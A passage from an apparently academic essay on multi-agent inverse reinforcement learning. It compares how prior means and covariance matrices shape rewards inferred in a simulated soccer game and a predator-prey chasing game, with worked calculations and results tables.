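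minimise ½(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ), subject to the inequalities.

This is a convex quadratic programme, so it has a single solution, which standard software can find. The solution is the reward in the feasible set nearest to the guess μ, where Σ defines the distance.

Equilibrium play can be more informative than the behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action, because players in such games often randomise. V(s) is the average value of A's actions, weighted by how often A uses them. No action can be worth more than this average, so every action A uses must be worth exactly V(s), which turns the inequality for that action into an equation.

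Suppose a penalty kick always scores if the keeper dives the wrong way, scores with probability x if both players choose left, and scores with probability y if both choose right. If the kicker goes left 60 per cent of the time in equilibrium, then 1 − y = 1.5(1 − x). The keeper's choices give the same equation. Both (x, y) = (0.8, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4) satisfy it, so no number of observed penalties could show which pair is correct.

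Freihaut and Ramponi point out that one Nash equilibrium can fit many rewards, some of which change the nature of the game. Lin, Beling and Cogill fix B's reward as the negative of A's, which rules out much of this ambiguity before they look at any behaviour.

### The soccer game

The pitch has four rows and five columns, with squares numbered 1 to 20 from the top left. A scores by carrying the ball to square 6 or 11 on the left edge, and B by carrying it to 10 or 15 on the right. At each step a player can move one square or stand still, and the player with the ball can shoot instead. If both land on the same square, the ball goes to the other player with probability β, which was 0.6 in the game the observer watched. After a goal or a missed shot, the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. The game has 800 states, because each player can be on any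 of 20 squares and either player can have the ball. The discount factor is 0.9.

A companion paper, *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014), lists the chance that a shot succeeds from each square, regardless of the opponent's position. For A, the chance is 1 from the two goal squares, then 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 over successive groups of four squares further away, and 0 from the two far corners. B's chances mirror A's.

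With six actions for each player, the reward vector has 800 × 6 × 6 = 28,800 entries. The equilibrium conditions give only 9,600 inequalities, one for each player, state and action, so the inferred rewards depend heavily on the prior.

Lin and colleagues built six priors by combining each of three means with each of two covariance matrices. The weak mean gives player A 0.8 points in every state where A has the ball and −0.8 where player B has it. The median mean is based on a guess about which edge of the pitch each player is attacking. It gives A one point for having the ball anywhere in the correct end column, 0.5 for a shot from anywhere, and zero otherwise, with the signs reversed for B. The strong mean is the same except that it uses the two actual goal squares instead of all four squares in the column. None of the three means includes how the chance of scoring changes across the pitch.

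The weak covariance matrix is the identity, which treats every entry as independent of every other. The strong matrix encodes two beliefs:

- The value of a shot depends only on where the shooter is.
- In any given state, all actions other than shooting are worth the same.

It does this by setting the correlation between two entries to 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether they should be equal, opposite or unrelated. Under the first belief, a shot from a given square has the same reward for all 20 positions of the opponent and whatever the opponent does. Under the second, all moves in a given state share one reward. By this count, the 28,800 entries fall into about 840 groups, with 800 for the states and 20 for each player's shots.

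The second belief also restricts potential shaping, much as assuming that rewards depend only on the state does. Shaping with most potentials would give some moves in a state higher rewards than others, which the matrix rules out.

### How a covariance matrix spreads evidence

Suppose two entries both have prior mean 0.5 and variance 1, and the data force the first up to 0.8. If the prior covariance matrix is the identity, the entries are uncorrelated and the second stays at 0.5, because moving it would make it less probable under the prior without improving the fit to the data.

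The strong matrix for a pair that should be equal is

Σ = [1 1; 1 1].

The matrix has two identical rows, so it is singular and has no inverse, but the quadratic programme requires Σ⁻¹. The matrix gives the difference between the two entries a variance of zero, and the penalty on that difference is calculated by dividing by this variance.

Lin, Beling and Cogill fixed this by using αI + Σ, with α = 0.0001. Each entry is then a value shared by its group, with variance 1, plus a small term of its own, with variance 0.0001. That term has a standard deviation of 0.01, so entries in the same group can differ only slightly.

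When the data push the first entry to 0.8, the best value for the second is now

0.5 + 0.3/(1 + α) = 0.79997.

The prior ties the two entries together strongly. Raising both by 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.045 to the objective, while raising only the first and leaving the second at 0.5 adds about 225. The prior is still formally soft, since an inequality from the data overrides it, but where the data don't constrain the second entry, it acts almost like a hard constraint. A larger α would weaken it, and with α = 1 the second entry would rise only to 0.65.

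In the soccer game, a single informative state can bound more than a hundred reward entries at once. If A would shoot from square 8 when B stands in one place, that choice bounds the value of every other shot from square 8, including shots in states where A would never take one.

### What the six priors recovered

Lin, Beling and Cogill computed the exact minimax policies for the true rewards and gave these to the method as input, so sampling error did not affect the results. They then measured the root-mean-square distance between the recovered and true scoring chances, over both players and all 20 squares.

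They also tested the learned rewards in new games. A third player, C, took A's place, computed a minimax policy from the learned rewards, and played 10,000 rounds against B, who knew the true rewards. The ball-exchange rate was 0.4, 1 or 0 instead of the 0.6 in the observed game, which made the test demanding because it changed the transitions. The table gives C's wins as a share of the rounds that had a winner.

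| Prior used by C | Error in scoring chances | Wins, β = 0.4 | Wins, β = 1 | Wins, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mean, weak covariance | 0.4535 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median mean, weak covariance | 0.2169 | 37.6% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong mean, weak covariance | 0.2058 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 49.3% |
| Weak mean, strong covariance | 0.0671 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Median mean, strong covariance | 0.0387 | 49.7% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
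| Strong mean, strong covariance | 0.0259 | 49.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| True rewards | 0 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Random play | – | 22.8% | 19.2% | 22.9% |

Replacing the identity covariance matrix with the strong one cuts the error by a factor of five to eight with every mean tested. Replacing the weakest mean with the strongest cuts it by a factor of about two and a half at most. In play, the rewards inferred from all three strong-covariance priors perform as well as the true rewards, to within roughly the noise of 10,000 games, although their errors differ by more than a factor of two.

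A flat guess of 0.8 for each of A's shots misses the true chances by 0.49, and a flat guess of 0.5 misses by 0.31. With the weak mean and the identity matrix, the error was 0.4535, which is scarcely better than the guess alone. With the strong matrix, the same guess and the same observations brought the error down to 0.0671. The matrix specifies only which scoring chances are equal, not what they are, so the differences between squares must have come from the players' behaviour. I think this is the best evidence in the paper that the data contributed substantially.

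The zero in the first row is worse than random play, perhaps because the weak mean rewards A for having the ball, whatever A does with it. If the estimate stays close to that mean, C has a strong reason to keep the ball and little reason to shoot, since a shot sends both players back to the start and may give B possession.

The median mean wrongly gives all four squares of the end column the same value. With the strong matrix, the data also corrected this error, and the recovered rewards showed that the goals were squares 6 and 11 for A and the corresponding pair for B.

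Accuracy fell even with the best prior when the players' behaviour was uninformative. Lin and colleagues repeated the strongest case with different exchange rates in the observed game, and the inferred scoring chances were less accurate at lower β. When the ball rarely changes hands, carrying it to the goal is safer than shooting. At β = 0.2, a player four contested squares from goal reaches it with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so nobody shoots from a square where the chance of scoring is 0.3 or 0.1. The observer can infer that such shots are not worth taking, but not how likely they are to score.

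### One player at a time, and without the zero-sum assumption

An observer who knows B's policy could treat B as part of A's environment and apply ordinary single-agent IRL. To test this shortcut in the companion paper, Lin and colleagues extended Qiao and Beling's programme, which allowed rewards to depend only on the state, so that rewards could also depend on A's own action. They gave this single-agent method the same kinds of prior as the two-player method, including the strong matrix. Its rewards tended to lie far from the true ones, and it did not recover A's scoring chances reasonably well under any of the three means, whereas the two-player method's rewards largely overlapped with the true ones.

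Lin, Beling and Cogill suggest that the single-agent method misses information about the equilibrium. The inequalities support this, because the method keeps those that prevent A from gaining by deviating but discards the equivalent ones for B. The strong covariance matrix can only spread information from the remaining inequalities across related rewards.

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2019) drops the assumption that the rewards sum to zero and gives each player a separate reward vector with its own Gaussian prior. For the soccer game, it assumes an adversarial equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium where a player is never hurt when the opponent deviates. This assumption again gives linear inequalities and a quadratic programme.

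In the paper, the reward is the chance of scoring as the player perceives it, so an observer could not infer it just by counting goals. A player who overrates their long shots, for example, will take too many.

The six priors were nearly the same as before, with 0.5 instead of 0.8 in the weak mean. The next table shows how often C won and lost over 5,000 rounds against a player with the true rewards. The remaining rounds were draws.

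| Prior used by C | Won / lost, β = 0.4 | Won / lost, β = 1 | Won / lost, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mean, weak covariance | 0% / 32.4% | 0% / 58.0% | 0% / 50.0% |
| Medium mean, weak covariance | 4.6% / 30.1% | 9.4% / 44.0% | 10.4% / 49.9% |
| Strong mean, weak covariance | 14.9% / 30.5% | 6.8% / 42.5% | 15.4% / 50.1% |
| Weak mean, strong covariance | 20.4% / 25.5% | 20.5% / 38.2% | 42.9% / 50.2% |
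| Medium mean, strong covariance | 24.9% / 24.9% | 25.1% / 24.8% | 50.0% / 50.0% |
| Strong mean, strong covariance | 25.3% / 24.8% | 25.0% / 24.8% | 50.1% / 49.9% |

The ordering largely holds. The worst prior with the strong matrix beats the best one without it at every exchange rate. But the mean matters more than it did in the zero-sum version. There, a weak mean with the strong matrix led to play as good as with the true rewards, apparently because knowing that B's reward was the exact opposite of A's made up for the poor guess. Here, the same combination loses almost twice as often as it wins at β = 1, and a better mean closes the gap.

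In the same paper, C also played against a player using single-agent rewards learned from the same prior. With a weak mean and the strong matrix, C won about a quarter of the rounds at an exchange rate of β = 0.4 and lost none. The single-agent player won rounds only with the medium mean and the strong matrix, taking about 10 per cent at the same exchange rate.

All these results assume complete knowledge of both policies. Lin and colleagues tested what happens without it in a smaller game with 72 states, where two players walk home across a grid. For this test they used a related linear programme instead of a Gaussian prior. They replaced the policies in some randomly chosen states with uniformly random play and inferred the rewards again. The normalised error was 0 with every state intact, 0.052 with one state replaced and 0.117 with fifteen, so a single wrong state caused nearly half as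 much error as fifteen. Likelihoods of one or zero cannot allow for a mistaken observation, and the estimated frequencies of a randomising player are never exactly right.

### Does covariance matter more than the mean?

The quadratic programme shows that this claim cannot be true in general, because in two extreme cases the mean alone determines the result, whatever Σ is. If μ equals the true reward, which is feasible, then μ is already the optimum and the solver returns it exactly. If μ is zero, the solver returns the all-zero reward, as it would have in the corridor.

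The mean also sets the scale of the estimated reward. The feasible set is again a cone, so doubling every entry of μ doubles every entry of the estimate. With a weak mean of ±1.6 instead of ±0.8, the scoring chances estimated with the strong matrix would double, and the error would rise from 0.0671 to around 0.5. C's win rate would stay the same, because doubling a reward does not change the minimax policy.

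*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2018), the journal version, analyses sensitivity to the prior and reaches a compatible conclusion. Lin and colleagues report that rewards further from the true reward tended to produce worse play, but that the distance was not an accurate guide to a reward's quality. They therefore judged their soccer results by play alone.

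One cell of the first table also goes against the ranking. With the identity matrix and β = 0, the strong mean won 49.3 per cent of decided rounds and the median mean 36.3 per cent. When nobody can take the ball away, the sensible plan is to carry it to the goal, so C only needs to know where the goal is, and the strong mean includes that information. The exception did not recur in the general-sum game, but it fits the logic of the method, because the useful half of the prior is the one that supplies information the new task requires and the data don't provide.

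A more serious problem is that the two halves of the prior, the mean and the covariance matrix, were not equally accurate. The strong matrix encoded two facts that held exactly, because the designers had written them into the rules of the game. Even the strong mean was a rough guess. It gave a shot from the far corner, which never scores, the same value as a shot from the goal square, which always scores. The experiments therefore compared correct structure with approximate values, and the correct structure produced better results.

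An analyst of real football would also have to guess at the structure. The two earlier entries with prior mean 0.5 could be shots from the same square, the first with a clear view of goal and the second with a defender in the way. The data fix the first at 0.8 but give no information about the second, whose true value is 0.2. The identity matrix, which assumes no connection between them, leaves the second at 0.5, an error of 0.3. The strong matrix moves it to 0.8, which doubles the error to 0.6. Setting α to 1 would limit the error to 0.45, which is still larger than the error with the identity matrix.

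## Tying the reward to a known feature: how the covariance penalty works

A covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of rewards, so it becomes too large to write down as the number of states grows. Wang and Klabjan studied a game with 390,625 states, for which the matrix would have about 150 billion entries. For prior knowledge, they instead used a single number for each state that measures how far apart the players are.

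In the chasing game, two predators and two prey move on a 5×5 grid. One agent controls both predators and another controls both prey, and players may share a cell. The distance between two players is the number of columns plus the number of rows between them. Each prey has a distance to its nearest predator, and D is the larger of these two distances. The predators' true reward is −D and the prey's is D.

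The observer does not know this rule, only that the reward has something to do with distance. In place of D, Wang and Klabjan therefore use D̄, the plain average of the four predator–prey distances. They fit a neural network R(s) by minimising a performance gap plus a regulariser φ. The gap is what equilibrium predators earn against the demonstrated prey, minus what the demonstrated predators earn against equilibrium prey. It is zero if the demonstrators play an equilibrium, and otherwise it measures their mistakes. The regulariser is

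φ(R) = c( cov(R, D̄) + |mean R| + |var R − ρ| ), with c = 0.25 and ρ = 5.

### The three terms

The covariance is the average over states of (R − mean R)(D̄ − mean D̄). It is negative when the reward tends to be below average in states where the players are further apart than average. Doubling R doubles the covariance, so this term alone would make the reward grow without limit.

The mean term does not worsen the fit, because the performance gap compares two trajectories of equal length, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. The variance term does conflict with the fit, because shrinking the reward also shrinks the gap.

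Both of these terms use absolute values, which keep their slope right up to the target and so can hold the solution exactly there until an opposing pull exceeds a threshold. With a squared penalty, the slope vanishes at the target, so any opposing pull moves the solution slightly off it.

At each update of the reward, Wang and Klabjan draw 64 demonstrated states, evaluate R and D̄ in each, and compute all three terms from those 64 pairs. These estimates are noisy. If the reward has variance 5 and the states are independent, the batch mean is typically off by about 0.28, and if the rewards are also normally distributed, the batch variance is typically off by about 0.9. Before using any of the demonstrated moves, Wang and Klabjan train the network for 5,000 iterations on φ alone.

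### A preferred reward, not a link between rewards

Wang and Klabjan describe this regulariser as an adaptation of the "strong covariance" prior from the soccer experiments, but the matrix of Lin and colleagues relates rewards only to one another, whereas the covariance penalty relates each reward only to an outside quantity, the distance.

The algebra shows where the penalty belongs in a Gaussian prior. Write w(s) for the weight on state s and m for the mean of D̄. Then

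cov(R, D̄) = Σ w(s) R(s) (D̄(s) − m),

which is linear in R. Suppose the analyst adds an ordinary quadratic penalty, (λ/2) Σ w(s)R(s)². Completing the square gives

c cov(R, D̄) + (λ/2) Σ w(s)R(s)² = (λ/2) Σ w(s) [R(s) + (c/λ)(D̄(s) − m)]² + constant.

This is the penalty for a Gaussian prior with mean −(c/λ)(D̄(s) − m) and independent entries. The covariance penalty has moved the prior's mean and left its covariance matrix diagonal. In the terms of the soccer experiments, it is a stronger μ with the weak Σ. (Wang and Klabjan's φ has a variance target instead of a quadratic penalty, so it isn't itself a Gaussian prior, but its covariance term still only pulls the reward towards one preferred shape.)

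In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) put distance explicitly into the prior mean. For a robot arm that has to move an object, their starting guess r⁰ is the negative sum of the distances from gripper to object and from object to goal, rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. A network then learns a correction r′ from pairwise comparisons of short clips. A Gaussian prior centred on r⁰ gives a penalty proportional to r′², but in practice they drop the penalty and keep r′ between −1 and 1.

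A mean and a covariance have different effects once there is data. Suppose two states have the same D̄ and the data raise the reward of one. If each state's reward is stored separately in a table, the covariance penalty leaves the other state's reward unchanged, apart from small adjustments to keep the overall mean and variance on target. A neural network may raise both, but only because it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

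An analyst can build a covariance matrix that lets distance carry evidence between states by setting R(s) = −b(D̄(s) − m) plus a small independent error, where the slope b is unknown and has variance t². The prior covariance between the rewards of s and s′ is then t²(D̄(s) − m)(D̄(s′) − m). If the data show that a state one unit beyond the mean distance has a reward of −2, the estimated slope is close to 2, and the predicted reward for a state two units beyond is close to −4. With b centred on zero, this prior leaves open whether distance is good or bad, whereas the covariance penalty treats distance as bad but carries no evidence from one state to another.

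### What the regulariser favours on its own

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a covariance can't be more negative than minus the product of the two standard deviations:

cov(R, D̄) ≥ −sd(R) sd(D̄).

Equality holds only when R is a decreasing linear function of D̄. So for any fixed reward variance, such a function gives the lowest covariance. Any variation in R unrelated to D̄ uses part of that variance without lowering the covariance.

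If all states in the chasing game are equally likely, two players differ by 1.6 columns and 1.6 rows on average, so D̄ has mean 3.2. The distance between one predator and one prey has variance 2.88. Averaging over the four pairs, some of which share a player, reduces the variance to 0.832, which gives a standard deviation of 0.912.

For a linear reward with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the regulariser is

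φ = 0.25( −0.912σ + |σ² − 5| ).

Raising σ towards √5 lowers both terms. Beyond √5 the variance term climbs at a rate of at least 4.47 per unit of σ, while the covariance term falls at only 0.912, so the minimum is at σ = √5 exactly. The reward that minimises φ is therefore

R(s) = −2.45(D̄(s) − 3.2),

and its φ is about −0.51. The all-zero reward scores 1.25. The network can represent this favourite exactly, because Wang and Klabjan feed it the differences between the players' coordinates and its units can compute absolute values. The warm-up on φ alone should thus leave the network close to a straight line in D̄, although the slope will differ somewhat because demonstrated states are not equally likely.

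A reward with mean zero, variance 5 and correlation −r with D̄ scores −0.51r, so moving from no relation with distance to a perfect one changes the score by 0.51. The performance gap adds up rewards over many steps with a discount factor of 0.9, so a steady difference of about 0.05 per step changes it by the same amount. That difference is small next to rewards with a standard deviation of 2.2. The demonstrations can therefore easily outweigh the covariance term when they distinguish between two rewards, but when they don't, even a tiny difference in φ determines which one is chosen.

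The reward that minimises φ also differs from the true reward in ways that affect play. Suppose the predators are in opposite corners of the grid, each on top of one prey. The four distances are 0, 0, 8 and 8, so D̄ is 4, but D is 0 and the predators get the best reward in the game. If both predators are instead in one cell and both prey are in another, three steps away, D̄ falls to 3 and D rises to 3. The reward that minimises φ is −1.96 in the first position and 0.49 in the second, while the true rewards are 0 and −3. The network therefore has to learn from the demonstrations that predators should split up and take one prey each.

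### When the scale collapses

Demonstrators who make mistakes usually leave a positive performance gap, which is easiest to reduce by shrinking the reward. The variance term has to prevent this shrinkage but can fail to do so.

Take a reward of fixed shape with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Rescaling the reward doesn't change how equilibrium players behave, so the performance gap is gσ, where g is the gap at a standard deviation of one. The covariance is likewise −κσ. For σ between 0 and √ρ, the quantity to minimise is

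L(σ) = gσ + c( −κσ + ρ − σ² ).

Because of the −cσ² term, this curve bends downwards, and its lowest point lies at one end of the range. At zero, L = cρ. At the target, L = (g − cκ)√ρ. The all-zero reward therefore wins when

g > c(κ + √ρ).

With c = 0.25, ρ = 5 and a reward linear in D̄ (κ = 0.912), the threshold is 0.79. For a reward unrelated to D̄, it is 0.56. Worse demonstrations raise g and move it closer to the point of collapse. Raising c or ρ protects more against collapse, but a larger c also strengthens the pull towards the straight line because Wang and Klabjan use one weight for all three terms; separate weights would avoid this.

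Gradient descent can collapse the reward well before this point, because it follows the local slope, g − cκ − 2cσ. At g = 0.6, L is still lower at the target (0.83) than at zero (1.25), but the slope is positive whenever σ is below 0.74, so a run that starts there shrinks σ to zero. A freshly initialised network often starts in this range because it gives nearly the same output everywhere. The warm-up prevents this collapse by leaving out the performance gap. The slope is then negative all the way up to √ρ, so σ reaches its target before the gap is added. After that, σ stays at the target until g exceeds c(κ + 2√ρ), or about 1.35, even though L is lower at zero once g passes 0.79.

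Batch noise puts the estimated variance sometimes above ρ and sometimes below it, which rounds off the sharp corner at the target. With g = 0.75 and normally distributed rewards, the variance would settle near 4.5 instead of 5, so a modest fall in the learned reward's spread is not a sign of collapse.

The trap exists because the variance term pushes less as the spread shrinks. *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (Dizayee, 2026) tested this weakness in image models. VICReg is a training method that stops a network from giving every image the same description by penalising any output whose standard deviation across a batch falls below a set value. Dizayee replaced the standard deviation with the variance, changed nothing else, and tried a wide range of penalty weights. At the default weight, both versions reached about 89.5 per cent accuracy on one standard image set. As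 the weight fell, the variance version collapsed somewhere between 0.4 and 0.35, while the standard-deviation version did not collapse until somewhere between 0.01 and 0.003, a threshold 35 to 130 times lower.

These ratios won't carry over to IRL. In Dizayee's models, the force that shrinks the outputs weakens as they shrink, so a push that also weakens can still match it. In the chasing game, the performance gap pulls with constant strength g at every scale, so the variance term is less able to match it near zero.

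Replacing |var R − ρ| with √ρ |sd R − √ρ| gives the all-zero reward the same penalty and keeps the threshold at 0.79. The slope is now constant below the target, so at g = 0.6 the reward grows back to the target from any positive spread. However, a reward already at the target moves away from it once g exceeds 0.79, whereas the variance form would hold it there until 1.35. The standard deviation form is therefore safer for a run that starts with a small spread, but the variance form is better at keeping the reward at the target after a good warm-up.

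Regularising the agent's policy instead of its reward can also prevent degenerate rewards, without changing their scale. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) does this to stop arbitrary constant rewards from explaining the expert's behaviour. It works for the same reason that a softmax agent's visible preferences rule out the all-zero reward.

### A penalty always chooses; a sign rule may not

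We can treat "the reward falls with distance" as a rule and exclude any reward whose covariance with distance is positive, or treat it as a preference, rank all the rewards by that covariance, and choose the one with the most negative value. The two approaches give very different results in the three-cell corridor.

The agent always heads for cell 0, and three of the corridor rewards that explain this behaviour have mean 0 and variance 2/3 after normalisation. The cells are at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the goal.

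| Reward (R0, R1, R2) | Covariance with distance | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | −0.667 | −1 |
| (1.155, −0.577, −0.577) | −0.577 | −0.87 |
| (1, −1, 0) | −0.333 | −0.50 |

The sign rule excludes none of them, nor any other normalised reward that fits the data. At angle θ the covariance is −(2/3) cos θ, which is negative across the whole arc of fitting rewards, from −30° to 84.8°. An agent that walks to cell 0 has already shown that it prefers cell 0 to cell 2, and with equal weights the covariance depends only on the difference between those two rewards, so the rule adds nothing to what the data imply.

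The penalty always selects the first candidate, (1, 0, −1), whichever candidate is the true reward. Neither more data nor a smaller c changes this, because nothing counteracts the penalty along the arc. If the second candidate is true, the selected reward has a high correlation with it (0.87), but the two differ when the goal is shut: the agent goes to cell 1 under the selected reward and is indifferent under the true one. If the third candidate is true, the correlation is 0.50 and the prediction is wrong.

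Economists face the same problem when they assume only the direction of an effect, such as that a rise in supply lowers the price. *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* (Baumeister and Hamilton, 2015) showed that the usual way of imposing such restrictions introduces an informative prior whose influence does not disappear as more data are collected.

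A sign rule can also be soft. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) penalises only values that violate the restriction. The equivalent here is c max(0, cov(R, D̄)), which is zero for every reward on the corridor's arc. This penalty doesn't assume that the reward is as closely tied to distance as possible, but the analyst still has to choose a reward from the arc or report the whole arc. If the choice depends on the optimiser's starting point and this goes unreported, it is even harder to defend than a penalty.

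### Choosing the feature, the sign and the weight

The covariance measures only the linear relationship between the reward and the feature. If an agent cares a great deal about the last few steps to a goal and hardly at all about greater distances, a penalty based on distance itself would favour the wrong shape of reward, and the analyst should use a nonlinear function of distance as the feature. This function could also be learned. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this for scores that depend on text length, by training a small nonlinear model to predict the score from the length and maximising the correlation between prediction and score. This method can detect a trend that a reward already has, but using it as a prior would be circular, because the function would be learned from the reward that the prior is supposed to guide.

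Some methods build the relation between reward and features into the reward's formula. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, by Syed and Schapire, follows earlier work in assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the reward depend on the distance between a state's features and a vector of learned parameters, so it can learn from the data where the agent wants to be. Both methods keep their formula even when the data contradict it, whereas a flexible network with a penalty can learn a different relation if the data support it. In the chasing game, a reward restricted to a function of D̄ could not represent the value of splitting up.

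If the reward can depend on the action or the next state, the optimiser can satisfy the penalty through potential shaping alone, and the resulting trend is not evidence about the agent's aims. Wang and Klabjan largely prevent this by letting the reward depend only on the state.

A wrong sign does the most damage where the data are weakest. In the corridor, a penalty that favours rewards rising with distance selects the far edge of the arc, (0.67, −1.15, 0.48), which is as far as the inequalities from the behaviour allow. A solution at this limit is a useful warning that the sign may be wrong. With richer data the error can be harmless. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues reversed the sign of their distance guess in a simulated task, and the robot still reached 100 per cent success, although an agent trained on the reversed guess alone could not learn the task. Their correction network receives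 the guess as an input, so it could learn that lower values were better. Because the correction lies between −1 and 1, it can reverse the order of two states only if their prior rewards differ by less than 2, or about two standard deviations. They also had thousands of direct comparisons, far more than an observer of habitual behaviour usually gets.

The weight c has no natural unit, because the covariance is measured in reward times distance. If Wang and Klabjan had used the sum of the four distances instead of the average, the covariance term would have been four times as strong with the same c. Because their performance gap is an average over the batch, φ counts for as much with a million demonstrations as with a thousand. In a Bayesian calculation, by contrast, the log-likelihood is a sum that grows with the data, so the prior counts for less as demonstrations are added.

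An analyst can avoid choosing c by limiting how much fit may be lost. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) includes this approach for classifiers that should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex. It measures unfairness by the covariance between the attribute and a person's signed distance from the classifier's decision boundary. One version maximises accuracy subject to a limit on this covariance, and the other minimises the covariance subject to a limit on lost accuracy. For rewards, the second version would minimise the covariance with distance among all rewards whose performance gap is within, say, 5 per cent of a benchmark. This tolerance is easier to explain than c = 0.25, but setting it to zero would still lead to (1, 0, −1) in the corridor.

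The correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, so it does not depend on the scale of either the reward or the feature. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the correlation within each training batch to separate the quality of a text from its length. But the correlation is undefined for a constant reward, and it gives no incentive to keep the reward large. In the collapse calculation, using the correlation lowers the threshold from 0.79 to c√ρ, or 0.56. The covariance is also linear in the reward, so noise in the batches averages out of its gradient. This is not exactly true of the correlation, because it is a ratio.

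Both measures push the relation with distance to its extreme. If the analyst expects a moderate relation, a penalty on the squared gap from a target correlation, such as (corr(R, D̄) + 0.87)², represents that expectation better. The target may well differ from zero even when the feature seems like a nuisance. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that a reward learned from expert texts may rightly keep some correlation with length, since matching the experts does not make length irrelevant. However, a target narrows down the reward less than a penalty that pushes the relation to its extreme. In the corridor, two rewards have a correlation of −0.87 with distance, (1.155, −0.577, −0.577) and (0.577, 0.577, −1.155). Both fit the observed behaviour, but they imply different behaviour when the goal is shut.

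Like the mean and the variance, the covariance depends on which states go into the average. Wang and Klabjan write that they hold the variance over the entire state space near ρ, but their formula averages over demonstrated states. Skilled predators stay close to the prey, so large distances are rarer in their demonstrations than on a random grid. In the hundred-step corridor recording, which is nearly all cell 0, the three candidates' correlations with distance are −1, −0.95 and −0.80. With equal weights, they were −1, −0.87 and −0.50. The straight line still scores best, but the penalty for departing from it is much smaller. The penalty does not constrain the reward of a state that never appears, so that reward depends on how the network extrapolates.

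The trend can also change when someone uses the reward elsewhere. Chen, Zhu and colleagues note that the covariance between reward and length can shift constantly while a language model trains, because the texts it produces keep changing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a correction for length on texts unlike those used to fit it. For one scoring model, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441, although the correction was meant to reduce it, and for another it did not change significantly. An analyst who wants the reward to fall with distance in a new environment should therefore measure the covariance on states from that environment. This requires only a list of the states and their distances, not demonstrations.

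## What the chasing game showed

Wang and Klabjan wanted to learn rewards from players who make mistakes. The soccer method requires every observed action to be the best one available, and few real players of a complicated game always choose the best action. Wang and Klabjan's experiment is also the main test of the covariance penalty, although its design makes it hard to tell how much the penalty contributed to the result.

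### The game and its demonstrators

Each of the four players can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right, and every move succeeds. When a predator lands on a prey, both stay on the grid and the game continues. Each agent moves two players at once, so it has 25 joint actions in every state. Because the true reward depends on whichever prey is farthest from its nearest predator, two predators that chase the same prey do badly.

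Wang and Klabjan had chosen the true reward, so they could compute near-equilibrium policies for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the predators earned −20.3 when both sides played these policies, about what they would earn if the crucial distance stayed at 2 forever. Predators moving at random earned −41.1 against equilibrium prey, and equilibrium predators earned −14.9 against prey moving at random.

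The demonstrators were these policies with errors added. At each step, every player had a fixed chance of turning 90 degrees away from its intended direction or, if it meant to stay, of making some other move. This chance was 5, 10 or 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, all four players made their intended moves at once on 41 per cent of steps.

The standard set of demonstrations contained 32,000 games of ten steps each, or 320,000 recorded states. Drawing that many states uniformly at random would cover only about 56 per cent of the game's 390,625 states, and actual play would cover fewer because it returns to the same kinds of position.

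### Learning from players who err

The performance gap can't be negative. If v* is what the predators earn when both sides play an equilibrium for a candidate reward, then

v(equilibrium predators, demonstrated prey) ≥ v* ≥ v(demonstrated predators, equilibrium prey).

The gap is the difference between the two ends, and the soccer method accepts only rewards that make it zero. Wang and Klabjan assume the demonstrators play decently but not perfectly, so they look for a reward that makes the gap small.

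We don't know what a demonstrator would do in a state missing from the record, so Wang and Klabjan let the demonstrator choose only the first move of each simulated game and use the equilibrium policies for the next 50 steps. The gap then measures how much reward is lost through a single recorded move, including its later consequences. A whole game of such moves can't lose much reward if no single move does.

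Training alternates between two steps. In the policy step, the algorithm looks for an equilibrium under the current reward. It trains each side against an opponent that is learning to exploit it. Nine out of ten updates go to the opponent, so the side in training nearly always faces an opponent that exploits it almost as well as possible. Wang and Klabjan prove that this search has no local maxima when policies are stored as tables, but the proof does not cover the neural networks they used.

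In the reward step, the policies stay fixed and the network adjusts the reward to reduce the performance gap plus the regulariser φ. Every 1,000 iterations, the algorithm checks how much a best-responding opponent could still gain, and it makes 20 reward updates only if that gain is below 3. A full run of 500,000 iterations therefore contains at most 10,000 reward updates that use the demonstrations.

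### The recovered rewards and policies

For comparison, Wang and Klabjan adapted two earlier methods and gave both the same φ. The first, which they call BIRL, is the Bayesian method from the soccer experiments. The second, DIRL, comes from a 2012 paper by Reddy and colleagues. It searches for a reward under which the demonstrators outperform a growing set of other policies.

The table gives the absolute value of each correlation with the true reward. The correlations for Wang and Klabjan's own method are all positive. The losses show how much worse one side did, as a percentage of the equilibrium result, when it used its learned policy against an equilibrium opponent.

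| Chance of an error | Method | Size of correlation | Predators' loss | Prey's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wang and Klabjan | 0.65 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| 5% | BIRL | 0.28 | 24.1% | 33.5% |
| 5% | DIRL | 0.31 | 197.0% | 38.9% |
| 10% | Wang and Klabjan | 0.68 | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| 10% | BIRL | 0.02 | 44.3% | 33.5% |
| 10% | DIRL | 0.15 | 100.0% | 41.9% |
| 20% | Wang and Klabjan | 0.66 | 13.3% | 9.3% |
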